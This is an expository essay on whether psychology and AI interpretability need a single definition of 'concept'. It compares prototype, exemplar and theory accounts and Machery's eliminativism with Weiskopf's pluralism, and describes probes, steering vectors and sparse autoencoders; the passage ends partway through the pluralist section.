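# Concept pluralism and eliminativism, and whether interpretability needs a single definition of "concept"

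## Three psychological theories of concepts, and the parts of a neural network that explanations use

Concept eliminativism is the view that a science should stop using the term "concept". The philosopher Edouard Machery defended it in his 2009 book *Doing without Concepts*, arguing that psychologists use the word for several kinds of stored knowledge that have little in common. Concept pluralists accept this variety but keep the word. The dispute is about the human mind, but the word is also common in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what artificial neural networks compute. Interpretability researchers ask whether a network contains the concept of a dog, praise or truth. They may need one definition of "concept", several definitions, or a different word. The choice depends partly on what the psychologists disagreed about and partly on what researchers can measure inside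 a network.

### From definitions to prototypes, exemplars and theories

Psychologists posit concepts because several abilities seem to draw on the same knowledge. Someone who knows about dogs can sort a new animal as a dog (categorization), guess that it shares some property with other dogs (induction), and understand a sentence with the word "dog" in it. In *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, Machery (2009) defines a concept of x as a body of information about x that a person keeps in long-term memory and uses by default in most of these higher cognitive abilities. Default information comes to mind automatically, so people who read that a cheetah can outrun a man agree at once, without considering newborn or arthritic cheetahs.

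A 1982 study by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, which Machery cites, supports this. Barsalou timed people as they checked whether a thing had a property. They took about as long to confirm that skunks smell after reading about a skunk under a willow as after reading about one that had stunk up the neighborhood. But they were slower to confirm that a roof can be walked on after an irrelevant sentence than after a relevant one. Apparently, some knowledge about a thing comes to mind in every context, and some only when the context makes it relevant.

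Philosophers often use "concept" differently, to mean whatever enables a person to have thoughts about dogs at all, including false ones. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reserves the word for the mental representation that refers to dogs, and calls the information that goes with it a "conception". The prototype, exemplar and theory accounts are all proposals about this information.

The oldest theory held that a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, gives an example from jury service. To convict someone of receiving stolen goods, the jury had to be sure that the accused possessed the property, that it had been stolen, and that the accused knew it was stolen. Early experiments used categories of the same sort. In 1956 Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin showed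 students an array of 81 figures and had them work out the rule that defined a class. Rules that joined several necessary features with "and" tended to be the easiest to discover.

Everyday categories fit definitions less well. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that games resemble one another in overlapping ways without sharing any defining feature. Hampton later interviewed people in depth about eight ordinary category terms. Only four of the terms had features that could supply a necessary rule, and the people interviewed could not pick those features out. They also reasoned in ways that are inconsistent with definitions. They agreed that a child's car seat is a chair and that a chair is furniture, but denied that the car seat is furniture.

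In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis proposed that people rely on a prototype, a stored summary of the properties typical of a category. *The Theory-Theory of Concepts*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of trees, whose summary includes bark, height, green leaves and nesting birds. Properties that are more common in trees carry more weight. To classify a new thing, a person adds up the weights of the properties it shares with the summary and accepts it as a member if the total is high enough. The proposal built on a 1968 experiment in which Michael Posner and Steven Keele created categories around random patterns of nine dots and taught people to sort patterns that resembled them. People could later classify the central patterns easily, even if they had never seen them in training.

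Prototypes offer a natural explanation of the typicality effect. People judge a penguin to be a poor example of a bird, and they categorize such atypical cases more slowly and less accurately. On the prototype account, this happens because a penguin shares fewer properties with the bird prototype. But the effect is weaker evidence for prototypes than it seems, because a sharply defined category can also have more and less typical members. Hampton, a longtime prototype theorist, points out that some British citizens are more typical than others, although the law defines citizenship.

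According to exemplar theories, people store representations of particular members of a category, such as Fido or Rover, instead of a summary of the category. These representations are called exemplars, and a person classifies a new animal by comparing it with them. An exemplar effect would be evidence for this view. It occurs when people perform better on an item that resembles a particular remembered member than on one that doesn't, even though the first item is no closer to the middle of the category.

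Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar (2020), in *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, looked for the effect under conditions meant to favor prototypes. They taught 67 people with little or no experience of rocks to sort photographs into ten kinds of igneous rock, using nine training examples of each kind and 540 training trials. The test added photographs of unseen rocks and near-copies of training photographs, which the experimenters had rotated, re-cropped and made slightly lighter or darker. All the test items were roughly the same distance from their category averages, so a pure prototype model predicts roughly equal performance on them. People did best on the training photographs, next best on the near-copies and worst on the unseen rocks. The order was the same a week later among the 58 who came back.

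If people used a prototype and also memorized some of the training pictures, that would explain why they did better on the old rocks, but not why they did better on the near-copies, which nobody had seen. The exemplar model also fitted the detailed pattern of answers far better than the prototype model, though it tended to underestimate how well people would do on the ordinary new rocks.

The third proposal came largely from developmental psychology. A theory of a category is stored causal, functional or law-like knowledge about its members. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone with a theory of sports cars knows more than that they are loud, fast, sleek and expensive. They also know that the engine explains the noise, the shape and engine contribute to the speed, and the speed and looks together explain the price. Using such knowledge would resemble causal reasoning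 more than counting matching features. *Causal reasoning with mental models* summarizes Bob Rehder's experiments as showing that people judge an item a better member of a category when its features fit the causal structure they attribute to the category. For example, if they take one feature to be the common cause of three others, they are sensitive to whether the features occur together as that structure predicts.

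In more dramatic cases, an animal's origin and appearance conflict. Frank Keil found that older children still call a horse a horse after someone paints stripes on it to make it look like a zebra. Lance Rips told adults about a bird-like creature that came to look and act like an insect after exposure to toxic waste, but still had bird-like young. They rated it more typical of an insect but, on average, more likely to be a bird.

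Hampton, Estes and Simmons (2007), in *Metamorphosis*, noticed that Rips's average ratings for category membership were near the middle of the scale, and repeated the experiment. Their first version reproduced the split between typicality and membership, but participants differed systematically in how they categorized. When separate groups gave the two kinds of rating, the split disappeared. Few people consistently treated a hidden essence as decisive regardless of other changes. More often, they gave extra weight to deep properties that cause other properties. Causal knowledge does affect categorization, but the claim that origin always outweighs appearance is too strong.

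### One moth, three answers

A hypothetical example with numbers shows how the three proposals differ. There are two species of moth, and each moth has a darkness score from 0 (white) to 10 (black). An observer has seen four moths of species A, a pale species with an occasional dark form, which scored 0, 0, 0 and 10. The observer has also seen four moths of species B, which scored 6, 7, 7 and 8. A new moth scores 9.8.

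A prototype model compares the new moth with a summary of each species, here the average. The average is 2.5 for A and 7 for B. The new moth is 7.3 from A's average and 2.8 from B's, so the model assigns it to B.

An exemplar model compares the moth with every stored member. In the version that Nosofsky and colleagues use, similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

similarity = exp(−c × distance)

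The number c sets how steeply it falls. The model sums the similarities within each species and turns the sums into a probability:

P(A) = (sum for A) / (sum for A + sum for B)

(The full model also raises each sum to a power, set to 1 here, which controls how consistently people choose the leading category.) With c = 1, the single dark A moth, 0.2 away, contributes about 0.82, and the three pale ones add almost nothing. The B moths contribute about 0.02, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.17, or 0.31 in all. The exemplar rule therefore gives A, with a probability of about 0.73.

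This result depends on the steep curve, which lets one close match outweigh four middling ones. With c = 0.5, the sums become about 0.93 for A and 1.05 for B, so the exemplar rule narrowly gives B as well. The answer therefore depends both on what a person has stored and on the process that uses it.

The observer then learns that a neighbor watched the moth hatch from an egg laid by a third species, C, and fed the caterpillar on a plant that darkens the wings. Anyone who believes that parentage determines a moth's species, and that diet can change its color, will answer C. Neither formula takes the new fact into account. One could add parentage as another dimension and weight it heavily, but somebody would then have to explain why it deserves that weight, and advocates of the theory view would say that this explanation is the theory they have in mind.

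Experiments rarely separate the procedures so cleanly, and an effect first credited to one theory may later be explained by another. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* also explores using summed similarity to explain typicality judgments, so the fact that penguins seem like odd birds does not by itself show that people store a summary. People may also use more than one procedure. In *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020) designed a learning task to encourage both prototypes and exemplars. Brain scans showed signs of both, in different regions, during the interim tests, but only signs of prototypes by the final test.

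According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the debate gradually gave way to acceptance that all three structures play a part in categorization and inference, even for the same subject matter. Researchers still disagree about what to conclude from this. Machery concludes that the three structures are different kinds of thing.

### What researchers read and change inside a network

Interpretability researchers have a different sort of evidence, because they can record every number a network computes. They could also ask it for typicality ratings, but they couldn't trust the reply to show how it works. A language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, takes in text and predicts what comes next. It has a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. That list is an activation, which some papers call a hidden state.

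In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) take 2,000 restaurant reviews from Yelp, half of them positive, and record the activation at the last token (word or word-piece) of each review, at a layer a little before the middle of the network. Each activation contains several thousand numbers, so one can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

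Early researchers hoped to find each concept, such as that of a favorable review, in a single position on the list, called a "neuron". This often fails because one neuron may respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for a direction, a vector in activation space that is supposed to represent the concept. The assumption that such directions exist is called the linear representation hypothesis. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard it as an approximation that works in some settings, not a universal law.

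The simplest way to get a direction is the mean difference, which is the average activation for the positive reviews minus the average activation for the negative reviews. For example, if each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 5) for positive reviews and (1, 4) for negative ones, the mean difference would be (2, 1).

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether the concept is present. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. With (2, 1) as the weights, a new review whose activation is (2, 6) gets a score of 2 × 2 + 1 × 6 = 10. This is above 8.5, the score of the point halfway between the two averages, so the probe classes the review as positive. Researchers often train the weights instead of taking them from the averages. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) converts each score into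 a probability and adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The trained direction can differ from the mean difference, which ignores how much reviews of the same kind vary. A trained probe can give less weight to numbers that vary a lot among positive reviews.

A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the network, but not that the network uses it, since the probe might be detecting something that merely occurs alongside praise.

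Steering tests for an effect. The researcher adds a vector to the activation while the network is running and lets the later layers carry on from the altered numbers:

new activation = old activation + strength × vector

Adding (2, 1) at a strength of 1 moves the average negative review from (1, 4) to (3, 5), the position of the average positive review. If the direction has the effect it is named for, the model should then write warmer text. Adding a direction at high strength can also change much else, so Sadeghi and Becker compare steering directions only at strengths that alter the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

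In all of this the researcher chose the concept first and labeled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reverses the order. It is a second network, which learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a large dictionary of vectors, under a penalty that allows only a few of them to be active at a time. A review's activation then becomes approximately a short sum:

activation ≈ a₁ × (vector 1) + a₂ × (vector 2) + …

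Nearly all the a's are zero. Researchers train the SAE without specifying concepts, such as praise, for it to find. After training, an automated procedure, usually involving another language model, examines the texts on which each dictionary element is active and writes a description. One element might be active on "delicious" and "friendly staff" and be labeled "praise for restaurants". Another might be active on complaints about parking, which the researcher had not thought to look for. The label is a guess about what training found, and it can be wrong even when the element is useful for reconstructing activations.

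The designer of a concept bottleneck model starts by naming attributes that people understand, such as food quality, service, price and noise. The model has to predict those first and then predict the star rating from them alone. A user who sees that the model has misjudged the service can correct that value and watch the rating change. According to Barez and colleagues, the drawback is that the designer traditionally needs a complete list in advance, and accuracy suffers if the list leaves out something relevant. Later variants recover accuracy by letting extra information through the bottleneck, but some of what then determines the rating has no name that people understand.

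Two researchers can agree on a concept's name and still represent it with different vectors, because the methods for finding a vector aren't guaranteed to give the same result. For each concept, Wu and colleagues collect 144 examples, half of which express the concept, and apply several methods. One takes the difference between the mean activations of the positive and negative examples. Another takes the direction along which the positive examples vary most, a third uses the weights of a trained probe, and a fourth learns the vector that makes the positive examples most likely when it is added to the activations.

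Barez and colleagues complain that the literature does not use "concept" clearly or consistently. For example, if a researcher says that a language model has the concept of a favorable restaurant review, this could mean that a probe can distinguish good reviews from bad ones, that adding a vector makes the model write effusive praise, or that an SAE contains an element someone labeled "praise". In a bottleneck model, it might mean only that the designer built the concept in.

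## Eliminativism: Machery's case for dropping the word "concept"

Machery starts from the evidence that people use prototypes, exemplars and theories alike, and ends by recommending that psychologists stop using the word "concept". His argument has five steps:

1. When psychologists use the word, they mean a body of information that comes to mind by default and serves most higher cognitive abilities.
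2. For most categories, a person has several such bodies of information, typically a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory. Each is a concept in its own right, not a part of some larger concept.
3. These have so little in common that concepts are not a natural kind, a class whose members share many scientifically important properties because of some common cause.
4. If a scientific term fails to pick out a natural kind, scientists should drop it unless the benefits of keeping it clearly outweigh the costs.
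5. For "concept", the benefits don't clearly outweigh the costs.

Machery still thinks people have concepts. *Doing without concepts by Edouard Machery* (2010), a review in the journal *Analysis*, calls the book's title misleading because Machery multiplies concepts instead of getting rid of them. On his view, someone who knows about dogs typically has at least three concepts of them. He wants psychologists to drop the word "concept" from their theories and stop looking for one theory of everything the word covers.

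### Information that comes to mind by default

The definition in the first step is partly a description of how psychologists talk and partly a proposal for tidier usage. It leaves out information that serves only one ability, such as a speaker's implicit knowledge of English syntax. It also leaves out what Machery calls background knowledge, which people call up only when the default information isn't enough for the task, such as the fact that newborn cheetahs are slow.

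The definition also distinguishes psychologists' concepts from those of philosophers, who typically ask what makes it possible to think about a thing at all. Prototype theorists don't have to claim that people need a dog prototype to think about dogs, so Machery considers many philosophical objections to their theories irrelevant.

The second step would be hard to defend without this separation. In a commentary published with Machery's summary of the book, the philosopher Georges Rey imagines someone whose prototype of a doctor is a man in a white coat. This person can still understand the thought of a young woman doctor in a dark coat. Rey holds that the concept is what stays the same when such pictures vary, and that the white coat belongs only to a conception of doctors. If he is right, prototypes, exemplars and theories are kinds of conception, and the differences between them don't divide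 concepts into kinds.

Machery replies that a good interpretation of a scientific term shouldn't make most of what scientists say with it false, and psychologists regularly say that concepts are prototypes or exemplars. This is a reasonable argument about what psychologists mean now, but it doesn't show that they would be worse off if they adopted the philosophers' meaning.

Other critics doubt that there is any default information. Judgments of typicality change with context. People consider cows and goats typical animals after reading a sentence about milking, but horses and mules after one about riding. They also rate birds differently when they take the point of view of someone from China. Barsalou found that different people's typicality ratings correlated at only about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match, and that one person's ratings on two occasions correlated at about 0.8. He concluded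 that people construct a concept in working memory to suit the situation, rather than retrieving a fixed one from long-term memory.

Machery thinks most of these results are irrelevant. Animals that people milk and animals that people ride are different categories, and someone who rates birds from another person's point of view isn't using their own concept. The 0.5 shows only that people differ. He counts the 0.8 in his favor, because it suggests that a person draws on the same stored information both times. To explain the remaining variation, he proposes that people first retrieve default information and then tailor it to the situation.

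But the 0.8 is weaker support than he suggests. It shows that people give similar answers when they face the same question again, whereas default information has to come to mind in different contexts. Barsalou's earlier skunk experiment is better evidence because it varied the context. A 2006 brain-imaging study by Weisberg and colleagues, which Machery also cites, is better evidence too. They trained people with unfamiliar tools and then gave them a visual matching task that required only knowledge of the tools' shapes. Brain areas that store information about how tools move still became active.

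Haley Vlach and colleagues point to children who seem to categorize differently from one task to the next. When children had to choose which of three objects shared a name with a sample, they used shape for rigid objects and material for deformable ones. When they answered yes or no about each object, they used shape for both. This is a problem for the view that a task simply reveals a stored concept. But Machery's view requires only that some information be present in every context, and the children's inconsistency doesn't rule that out.

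### When two bodies of information are two concepts

A concept hybridist accepts that people have all three types of default information about dogs but says that it makes up a single concept. To reject this view, Machery needs a way to tell one concept with several parts from several concepts. He proposes two tests, and if two pieces of information fail either test, they belong to different concepts.

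By one test, which he calls "connection", two pieces of information belong to the same concept only if retrieving and using one makes the other easier to retrieve and use. Suppose someone classifies a liquid as water because it is transparent. If this doesn't help them recall that water consists of H2O molecules, they have two concepts of water.

The other test, coordination, is that the two pieces of information must not lead to conflicting judgments that the person regards as equally authoritative. For example, a person may believe that grandmothers have gray hair and that a grandmother is the mother of a parent. These beliefs conflict when the person meets a young-looking grandmother. If the person then goes by the family relationship, they are treating gray hair as only a rule of thumb, and both beliefs can still belong to one concept.

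In the first section's hypothetical example, the moth's darkness suggested species B, while its parentage suggested species C. An observer who gives up B on learning the moth's parentage has coordinated the information, but one who continues to think that the moth both is and isn't a B, with neither judgment overriding the other, has two concepts of B.

Hybridists say that the parts of a concept pass both tests, so Machery only has to show that prototypes, exemplars and theories fail one. He relies mainly on coordination, and much of his evidence is about water. In *Water Is Not H2O*, Malt (1994) asked people how much H2O there was in various liquids, some of which English speakers call "water". If people thought that H2O is what makes a liquid water, their estimates should have predicted which liquids are called "water". The estimates predicted this poorly, whether Malt used the presence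 of H2O or its proportion. Participants put tea at 91 percent H2O and salt water at 83 percent, although salt water is a kind of water and tea presumably isn't. Malt ran four experiments with 159 undergraduates and concluded that belief in an essence may not fully explain what people count as water.

Machery infers that people have both a theoretical concept of water, on which anything made of H2O is water, and a prototype based on water's source, uses and appearance. But the results would also fit a single concept in which chemical composition is one of several weighted properties. Failing the coordination test requires one person to make two conflicting judgments and give neither priority, and Malt's ratings don't show that.

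Later work comes closer. Philosophers have long discussed Twin Earth, an imaginary place with a liquid that is clear and drinkable like water but made of an invented substance, XYZ, instead of H2O. The standard philosophical intuition is that this liquid isn't water. In four studies reported in *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2017) found that ordinary people don't share this intuition. Instead, people have two opposing criteria for being water, one based on superficial features and one on deeper causal properties.

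Machery and Selja Seppälä tested for the conflict by asking people about pairs of sentences such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Depending on the pair, between 20 and 80 percent of participants accepted both. Machery suggests that people retrieve a theory of tomatoes when they read one sentence and a prototype when they read the other.

The words "in a sense" may partly explain why people accepted the contradictions, since they invite the reader to look for an interpretation that makes the sentence true. Machery suspects that people would accept the contradictions without the hedge, but he concedes that there is no clear evidence for this. He also changes his mind about what people have two concepts of. In his original summary, they have two concepts of tomato, but in his reply to critics he says that the word "vegetable" is ambiguous. That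 would still give people two concepts of something, but an ordinary ambiguity between a botanical and a culinary sense of "fruit" or "vegetable" wouldn't show that they have separate concepts of most of the things they know about. Hybridists object more fundamentally that parts of one concept needn't be coordinated in this way.

### The evidence for separate kinds

Machery's heterogeneity hypothesis is that concepts divide into several kinds with little in common, and that people usually have several concepts for one category. He grants that it would be fairly uncontroversial to say only that people know what dogs are typically like, remember particular dogs and understand some causal facts about them. But he also claims that these are separate bodies of default information, which people often use in separate processes. If he is right, people have three ways of categorizing something as a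 dog.

This would change how psychologists should interpret their experiments. They have often looked for an effect that only one theory explains, and then counted it against the rival theories. But if people have both exemplars and prototypes, an exemplar effect in one experiment is no reason to doubt that people use prototypes in another.

Machery describes three sorts of evidence that would support the hypothesis. One would be that different kinds of concept best explain people's performance on different tasks. He finds examples in research on induction. People are often more willing to extend a property from one category to another when the two are similar, which makes sense if they are comparing prototypes or exemplars. In 2000 Proffitt and colleagues asked tree experts (landscapers, taxonomists and park maintenance workers) to judge how strongly facts about some trees supported conclusions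 about others. Their answers, and the reasons they gave, suggested that they often thought about possible causal mechanisms instead of typicality.

The evidence about categorization is more disputed. Machery relies on work by David Smith and John Paul Minda, including a 1998 paper in which a prototype model fitted some people's answers better than an exemplar model did. Safa Zaki and Joe Cruz object that the exemplar model in these comparisons could not capture how consistently individuals respond, because it did not raise each sum to a power. In the moth example, raising each sum to the power of 3 would lift the probability of species A from 0.73 to 0.95.

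Without that adjustment, an exemplar model will poorly fit the answers of someone who nearly always answers A, even if that person is using exemplars. When Robert Nosofsky and Zaki let the power vary, the exemplar model consistently did better than the prototype model. Zaki and Nosofsky also found a confound in the dot-pattern experiments that Machery cites for prototypes. Machery doesn't discuss this debate in the book, and he cites the 1998 paper for two claims that are hard to reconcile. In his summary he cites it as evidence that people rely on exemplars when they have little experience with a class, but in his reply he cites it as evidence that people acquire prototypes before exemplars.

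Even if people use both remembered examples and typical features, they may use them in the same process. James Virtel and Gualtiero Piccinini make this point about Malt's 1989 experiments, in which people seemed to compare new items with remembered ones under some conditions and look for typical features under others. The results might show that people store both kinds of information, but they don't show that there are two processes. Virtel and Piccinini also doubt that the experiments show people storing exemplars of natural categories, because some of the pictures showed what a typical member of a species looks like, with nothing to distinguish individuals, and the other experiments used artificial categories.

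Thomas Blanchard raises a different difficulty for theories, which is that Keil's and Rips's experiments put people under no time pressure. Participants deciding about a strangely altered animal could have stopped to consult their background knowledge. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman failed to reproduce Rips's results when they asked people to answer quickly. If theories are background knowledge, they aren't concepts by Machery's own definition, and he loses the member of the trio that differs most from the other two.

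Machery replies that speed is only a sign of default retrieval and that the essential requirement is retrieval in every context. This answers the objection about the absence of time pressure, but it doesn't show that people retrieve theories in every context. A 2006 study by Luhmann and colleagues supports him better, because participants used causal knowledge about fictional animals even when they had to respond as fast as possible. But the researchers suggested that participants had simply given causal features more weight in an ordinary similarity comparison. If so, theories would be part of the information people retrieve by default, but the study would not be evidence that people use them in a different kind of process.

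Conflict between processes would be another sort of evidence. If two processes run at once and give different answers, people should be slower, or more likely to change their answer on another occasion, than when the processes agree. A theory with only prototypes doesn't predict this pattern, so the prediction helps Machery answer Zaki and Cruz's complaint that a theory with three systems can accommodate almost any result.

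Machery's main example is a 1991 study by Scott Allen and Lee Brooks, in which people had both a rule for a category and memories of particular members, and the two could lead to conflicting judgments. Edward Smith and colleagues replicated the findings in 1998 and reported that two brain networks were involved. These findings are more direct evidence that people can represent a category in two ways than a comparison of how well models fit would be. But one of the two representations was a rule, which isn't among Machery's three kinds.

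The remaining kind of evidence is dissociation, where one ability survives damage that impairs another. E.P., a patient with amnesia, couldn't recognize items he had seen before or add new exemplars to his long-term memory, but he could still classify simple dot patterns, apparently by using a prototype. However, Thomas Palmeri and Marci Flanery showed that people can do well on the same test without having seen the category before, by relying on short-term memory. Machery therefore accepts that E.P.'s case doesn't show that he used prototypes without exemplars. A convincing double dissociation would also require a patient with the opposite pattern, and Brett Hayes and Lauren Kearney warn that single-process models can produce even double dissociations.

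Machery reports one exception to this pattern. When people combine concepts into a more complex one, they draw on prototypes, exemplars and theories, but seem to do so in a single process. This is consistent with his hypothesis, which is only that people often use the three in different processes, but it is the kind of shared fact about concepts that he thinks is scarce. He still argues for separate processes in induction, citing the causal asymmetry effect as evidence that causal reasoning isn't a similarity comparison. The case for separating theories from the other two is therefore stronger than the case for separating prototypes from exemplars. Machery says his conclusion would hold even if only theories had their own process.

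### Further kinds of concept

If concepts are as varied as Machery says, there may be more than three kinds. Pierre Poirier and Guillaume Beaulac argued in response to the book that definitions are a further kind after all. The Allen and Brooks study fits their point well, since its participants used a rule.

Sangeet Khemlani and Geoffrey Goodwin make a related argument about concepts that people build with "and", "or" and "not". Laws and procedures often have this structure, as do Machery's own tests for counting concepts. People make characteristic mistakes with such concepts. For example, many people think that a large green object fits the description "green and large, or else green", where "or else" means that exactly one of the two parts is true. Only a small green object fits, because both parts are true of a large one. Khemlani and Goodwin see no way to explain this error with prototypes,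 exemplars or theories.

Machery finds the illusions striking and agrees that people can learn rules, but he objects that natural categories, outside contrived laboratory conditions, don't have the definitions that rule-based accounts assume. That is a good reason to doubt that the concept of a dog is a definition, but a poor reason to leave definitions off the list altogether, since a juror deciding whether someone received stolen goods uses one outside the laboratory. Machery says his list may be incomplete. A fourth kind would make concepts even more varied, and the three words he offers as replacements would not cover everything that "concept" did.

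In *Some Comments on Doing Without Concepts* (2009), an online exchange about Machery's book, Machery noted that Malt and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad both basically agreed that psychologists should drop the word "concept", though for reasons very different from his. In his summary, Machery lists Malt and Steven Sloman among those who think that people assemble concepts in working memory for the task at hand. On that view, there may be no default information for his definition to pick out, and people's varying judgments about water would reflect what they put together on different occasions rather than two concepts stored in long-term memory. Malt would therefore support the conclusion but reject the first step of Machery's argument and one of the main interpretations behind the second.

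Malt also points out, as Hampton does in his commentary, that the "exemplars" of furniture in experiments are often chairs and tables in general, which look more like prototypes of narrower categories. Machery reserves the word "exemplar" for representations of individuals. He says that if people do represent furniture by a set of narrower prototypes, then broad categories may work differently from ones like dogs, and concepts are more varied than he thought.

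Machery's way of dividing concepts has no obvious stopping point. Guy Dove cites patients with brain damage, some of whom have trouble with words that are easy to visualize and others with words that are hard to visualize. He infers that people store conceptual knowledge in several formats, some perceptual and some not. Prototypes would then presumably come in different formats too, and by Machery's reasoning psychologists might have to give up "prototype" as well. Machery isn't yet convinced that the perceptual representations are concepts, since people may use them only in particular circumstances. Without some such limit, his argument for dropping "concept" could also rule out the terms he wants to replace it with.

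### Shared properties and natural kinds

Even if prototypes, exemplars and theories are separate concepts, they may still have much in common. All three are bodies of information that people keep in long-term memory and use in higher cognition.

Machery answers that psychologists used these similarities to decide what to call a concept, so they didn't discover them by studying concepts. Similarly, someone who collects only objects weighing less than a kilogram discovers nothing by finding that they are all light. A natural kind has to support further generalizations. Samples of water, for example, share many properties because they consist of the same molecules. Prototypes, exemplars and theories contain different types of information, and in Machery's view people use them in different processes and probably acquire them in different ways.

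This answers the simplest version of the objection, but Richard Samuels and Michael Ferreira have a better one. They argue that the properties in Machery's definition tend to occur together because of how long-term memory works. On a widely accepted account of natural kinds, which Machery has endorsed, that is roughly what makes something a natural kind. Concepts can be a natural kind even though they divide into narrower kinds, just as metal can be one even though it includes gold and lead. Few generalizations hold of all concepts, but this is unsurprising because broad kinds support fewer generalizations than narrow ones, and psychology supports fewer than chemistry.

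Machery insists that a natural kind must support a large number of generalizations. He says there may be no exact cutoff, but white and black still differ even though there is no exact point at which one becomes the other. That is true, but it doesn't show whether concepts support enough generalizations to be a natural kind. His reply would be stronger if he compared concepts with a kind that psychologists already accept.

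The claim about acquisition is also disputed. Yevdokiya Yermolayeva and David Rakison cite studies in which babies can tell their mother's face from a stranger's at three months, extract an average from a series of faces at six months, and show some theory-like knowledge of people's goals at ten months. They suggest that one learning system produces all three kinds of knowledge in succession. Machery replies that a memory of an individual isn't an exemplar in his sense unless it is also used for tasks such as categorization. He adds that medical students learn causal theories before they see particular cases or form prototypes. The medical example is evidence against a fixed order, but a single system could presumably learn in more than one order.

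David Danks tries to unify the theories of concepts mathematically. He uses graphical models, which represent relationships as a network of points and links, with numbers for the strength of each relationship. Danks has proved that each prototype theory, each exemplar theory and each computationally precise version of the theory view corresponds to a class of graphical models that behaves exactly as the theory does. Machery objects that differential equations describe animal populations, nerve impulses and money, which are not a single kind of process. His objection seems right if the aim is to identify the processes in people's heads. But Danks's result does show that differences in behavior alone don't require us to posit three unrelated systems.

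### From a presumption to a recommendation

Machery asks whether a term helps scientists achieve their goals, especially classifying things usefully. If the term doesn't pick out a natural kind, there is only a presumption against it, and scientists still have to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of keeping it. Earlier philosophers who argued for eliminating a term often started from a definition of, say, "belief", claimed that nothing satisfies it, and concluded that there are no beliefs. Machery avoids this approach because it depends on unresolved questions about how words refer to things.

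The main benefit of keeping the word that Machery considers is convenience, since without it psychologists would sometimes need a phrase such as "bodies of knowledge used in higher cognition". He thinks they could live with this, and that using such a clumsy phrase would make them less likely to look for properties that all concepts share. Against keeping the word, he argues that it encourages psychologists to compete over a single theory and distracts them from how the different processes interact. For instance, little is known about what triggers each process outside the laboratory, or how the mind chooses between them when their results conflict.

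Nina Strohminger and Bradley Moore object that Machery gives almost no evidence that the word has held anyone back. His own book surveys a large body of successful research, much of which came from rivalry between the theories. They also warn that dividing a subject too eagerly can do harm. Psychologists long treated short-term and long-term memory as separate systems, but Jonides and colleagues concluded in a review that the two rely on the same mechanisms.

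Machery finds it plausible that psychologists would do more to study how prototypes, exemplars and theories interact if they stopped theorizing about concepts in general, though he admits that this part of his case is partly speculative. The experiments on water, trees and dot patterns don't test this prediction about how researchers would behave.

Several commentators worry that the argument would eliminate too much. "Representation", "module", "algorithm" and "nutrient" probably don't pick out natural kinds either, but scientists find them useful. Machery answers that the word "representation" doesn't encourage a misguided search, because psychologists aren't looking for a theory of representations in general, as they are for concepts. But this also suggests a milder remedy than elimination, since psychologists could give up the search and keep the word "concept".

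Because there is so little evidence about how the word "concept" affects research, the final step of Machery's argument depends heavily on where he puts the burden of proof. Under his rule, a term that doesn't pick out a natural kind should be dropped unless the benefits of keeping it *clearly* outweigh the drawbacks, so a rough balance counts against it. Someone who thinks that reformers should first demonstrate the harm could accept everything he says about prototypes, exemplars and theories and still keep talking about concepts, as the pluralist Daniel Weiskopf does.

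## Pluralist, hybrid and functional accounts that keep the word

Weiskopf (2009), in *The plurality of concepts*, agrees with Machery that people have several kinds of concepts, often for the same category. He still wants psychologists to keep the word "concept", mainly because he defines concepts by the job they do. Things that do the same job form a functional kind, whatever they are made of. Clocks, for example, all tell the time, although some contain springs and others quartz crystals.

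### One job, several kinds of concept

Weiskopf's argument has four steps:

1. Psychologists posit concepts because they need something that plays a certain role in explaining thought.
2. Concepts are therefore whatever best fills that role.
3. Several distinct kinds of mental structure fill it.
4. Concepts are therefore of several distinct kinds.

To fill the role, a concept has to represent something, such as cats. People also have to use it in categorization, which for Weiskopf includes inferring a thing's category from its properties and its properties from its category. For example, they can infer that an animal is a bird from its feathers and chirping, or infer that it lays eggs from its being a bird. A concept also has to combine with other concepts. Someone who can think about black cats can also think about angry black cats, and someone who can think that some clowns like firemen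 can also think that some firemen like clowns.

This role doesn't include default retrieval, which Machery made part of his definition. Weiskopf allows that people may have default representations, but he holds that knowledge that comes to mind only in certain contexts can also be a concept.

The third step depends on experiments. Weiskopf's list includes prototypes, exemplars, causal models, which correspond roughly to Machery's theories, and ideals. An ideal represents the best features a member of a category could have, which may not be typical. For example, the ideal diet food has no calories, though typical diet foods have some. Barsalou found that when people judge how good an example something is of a category with a purpose, such as camping equipment, they consider how close it is to an ideal and hardly at all how typical it is.

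The evidence for causal models includes a 2005 study by Rehder and Burnett, who taught people about categories in which one feature causes three others. When an item lacked the cause, people generally thought it less likely to be a member the more of the effects it had, and they judged that an item with all three effects probably wasn't one. If people simply added up typical features, each additional effect would make membership seem more likely.

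Which structure people use depends partly on the task. In a 1994 experiment, Whittlesea and colleagues showed people two items and asked which one belonged to a category. People relied on remembered examples when the items were side by side, but on general knowledge of the category when they were in a column, a layout that emphasized what the items had in common. In 1998 Yamauchi and Markman found that people who learned categories by labeling the members remembered particular ones, especially the exceptions, while people who learned the same categories by inferring missing features acquired something like a prototype.

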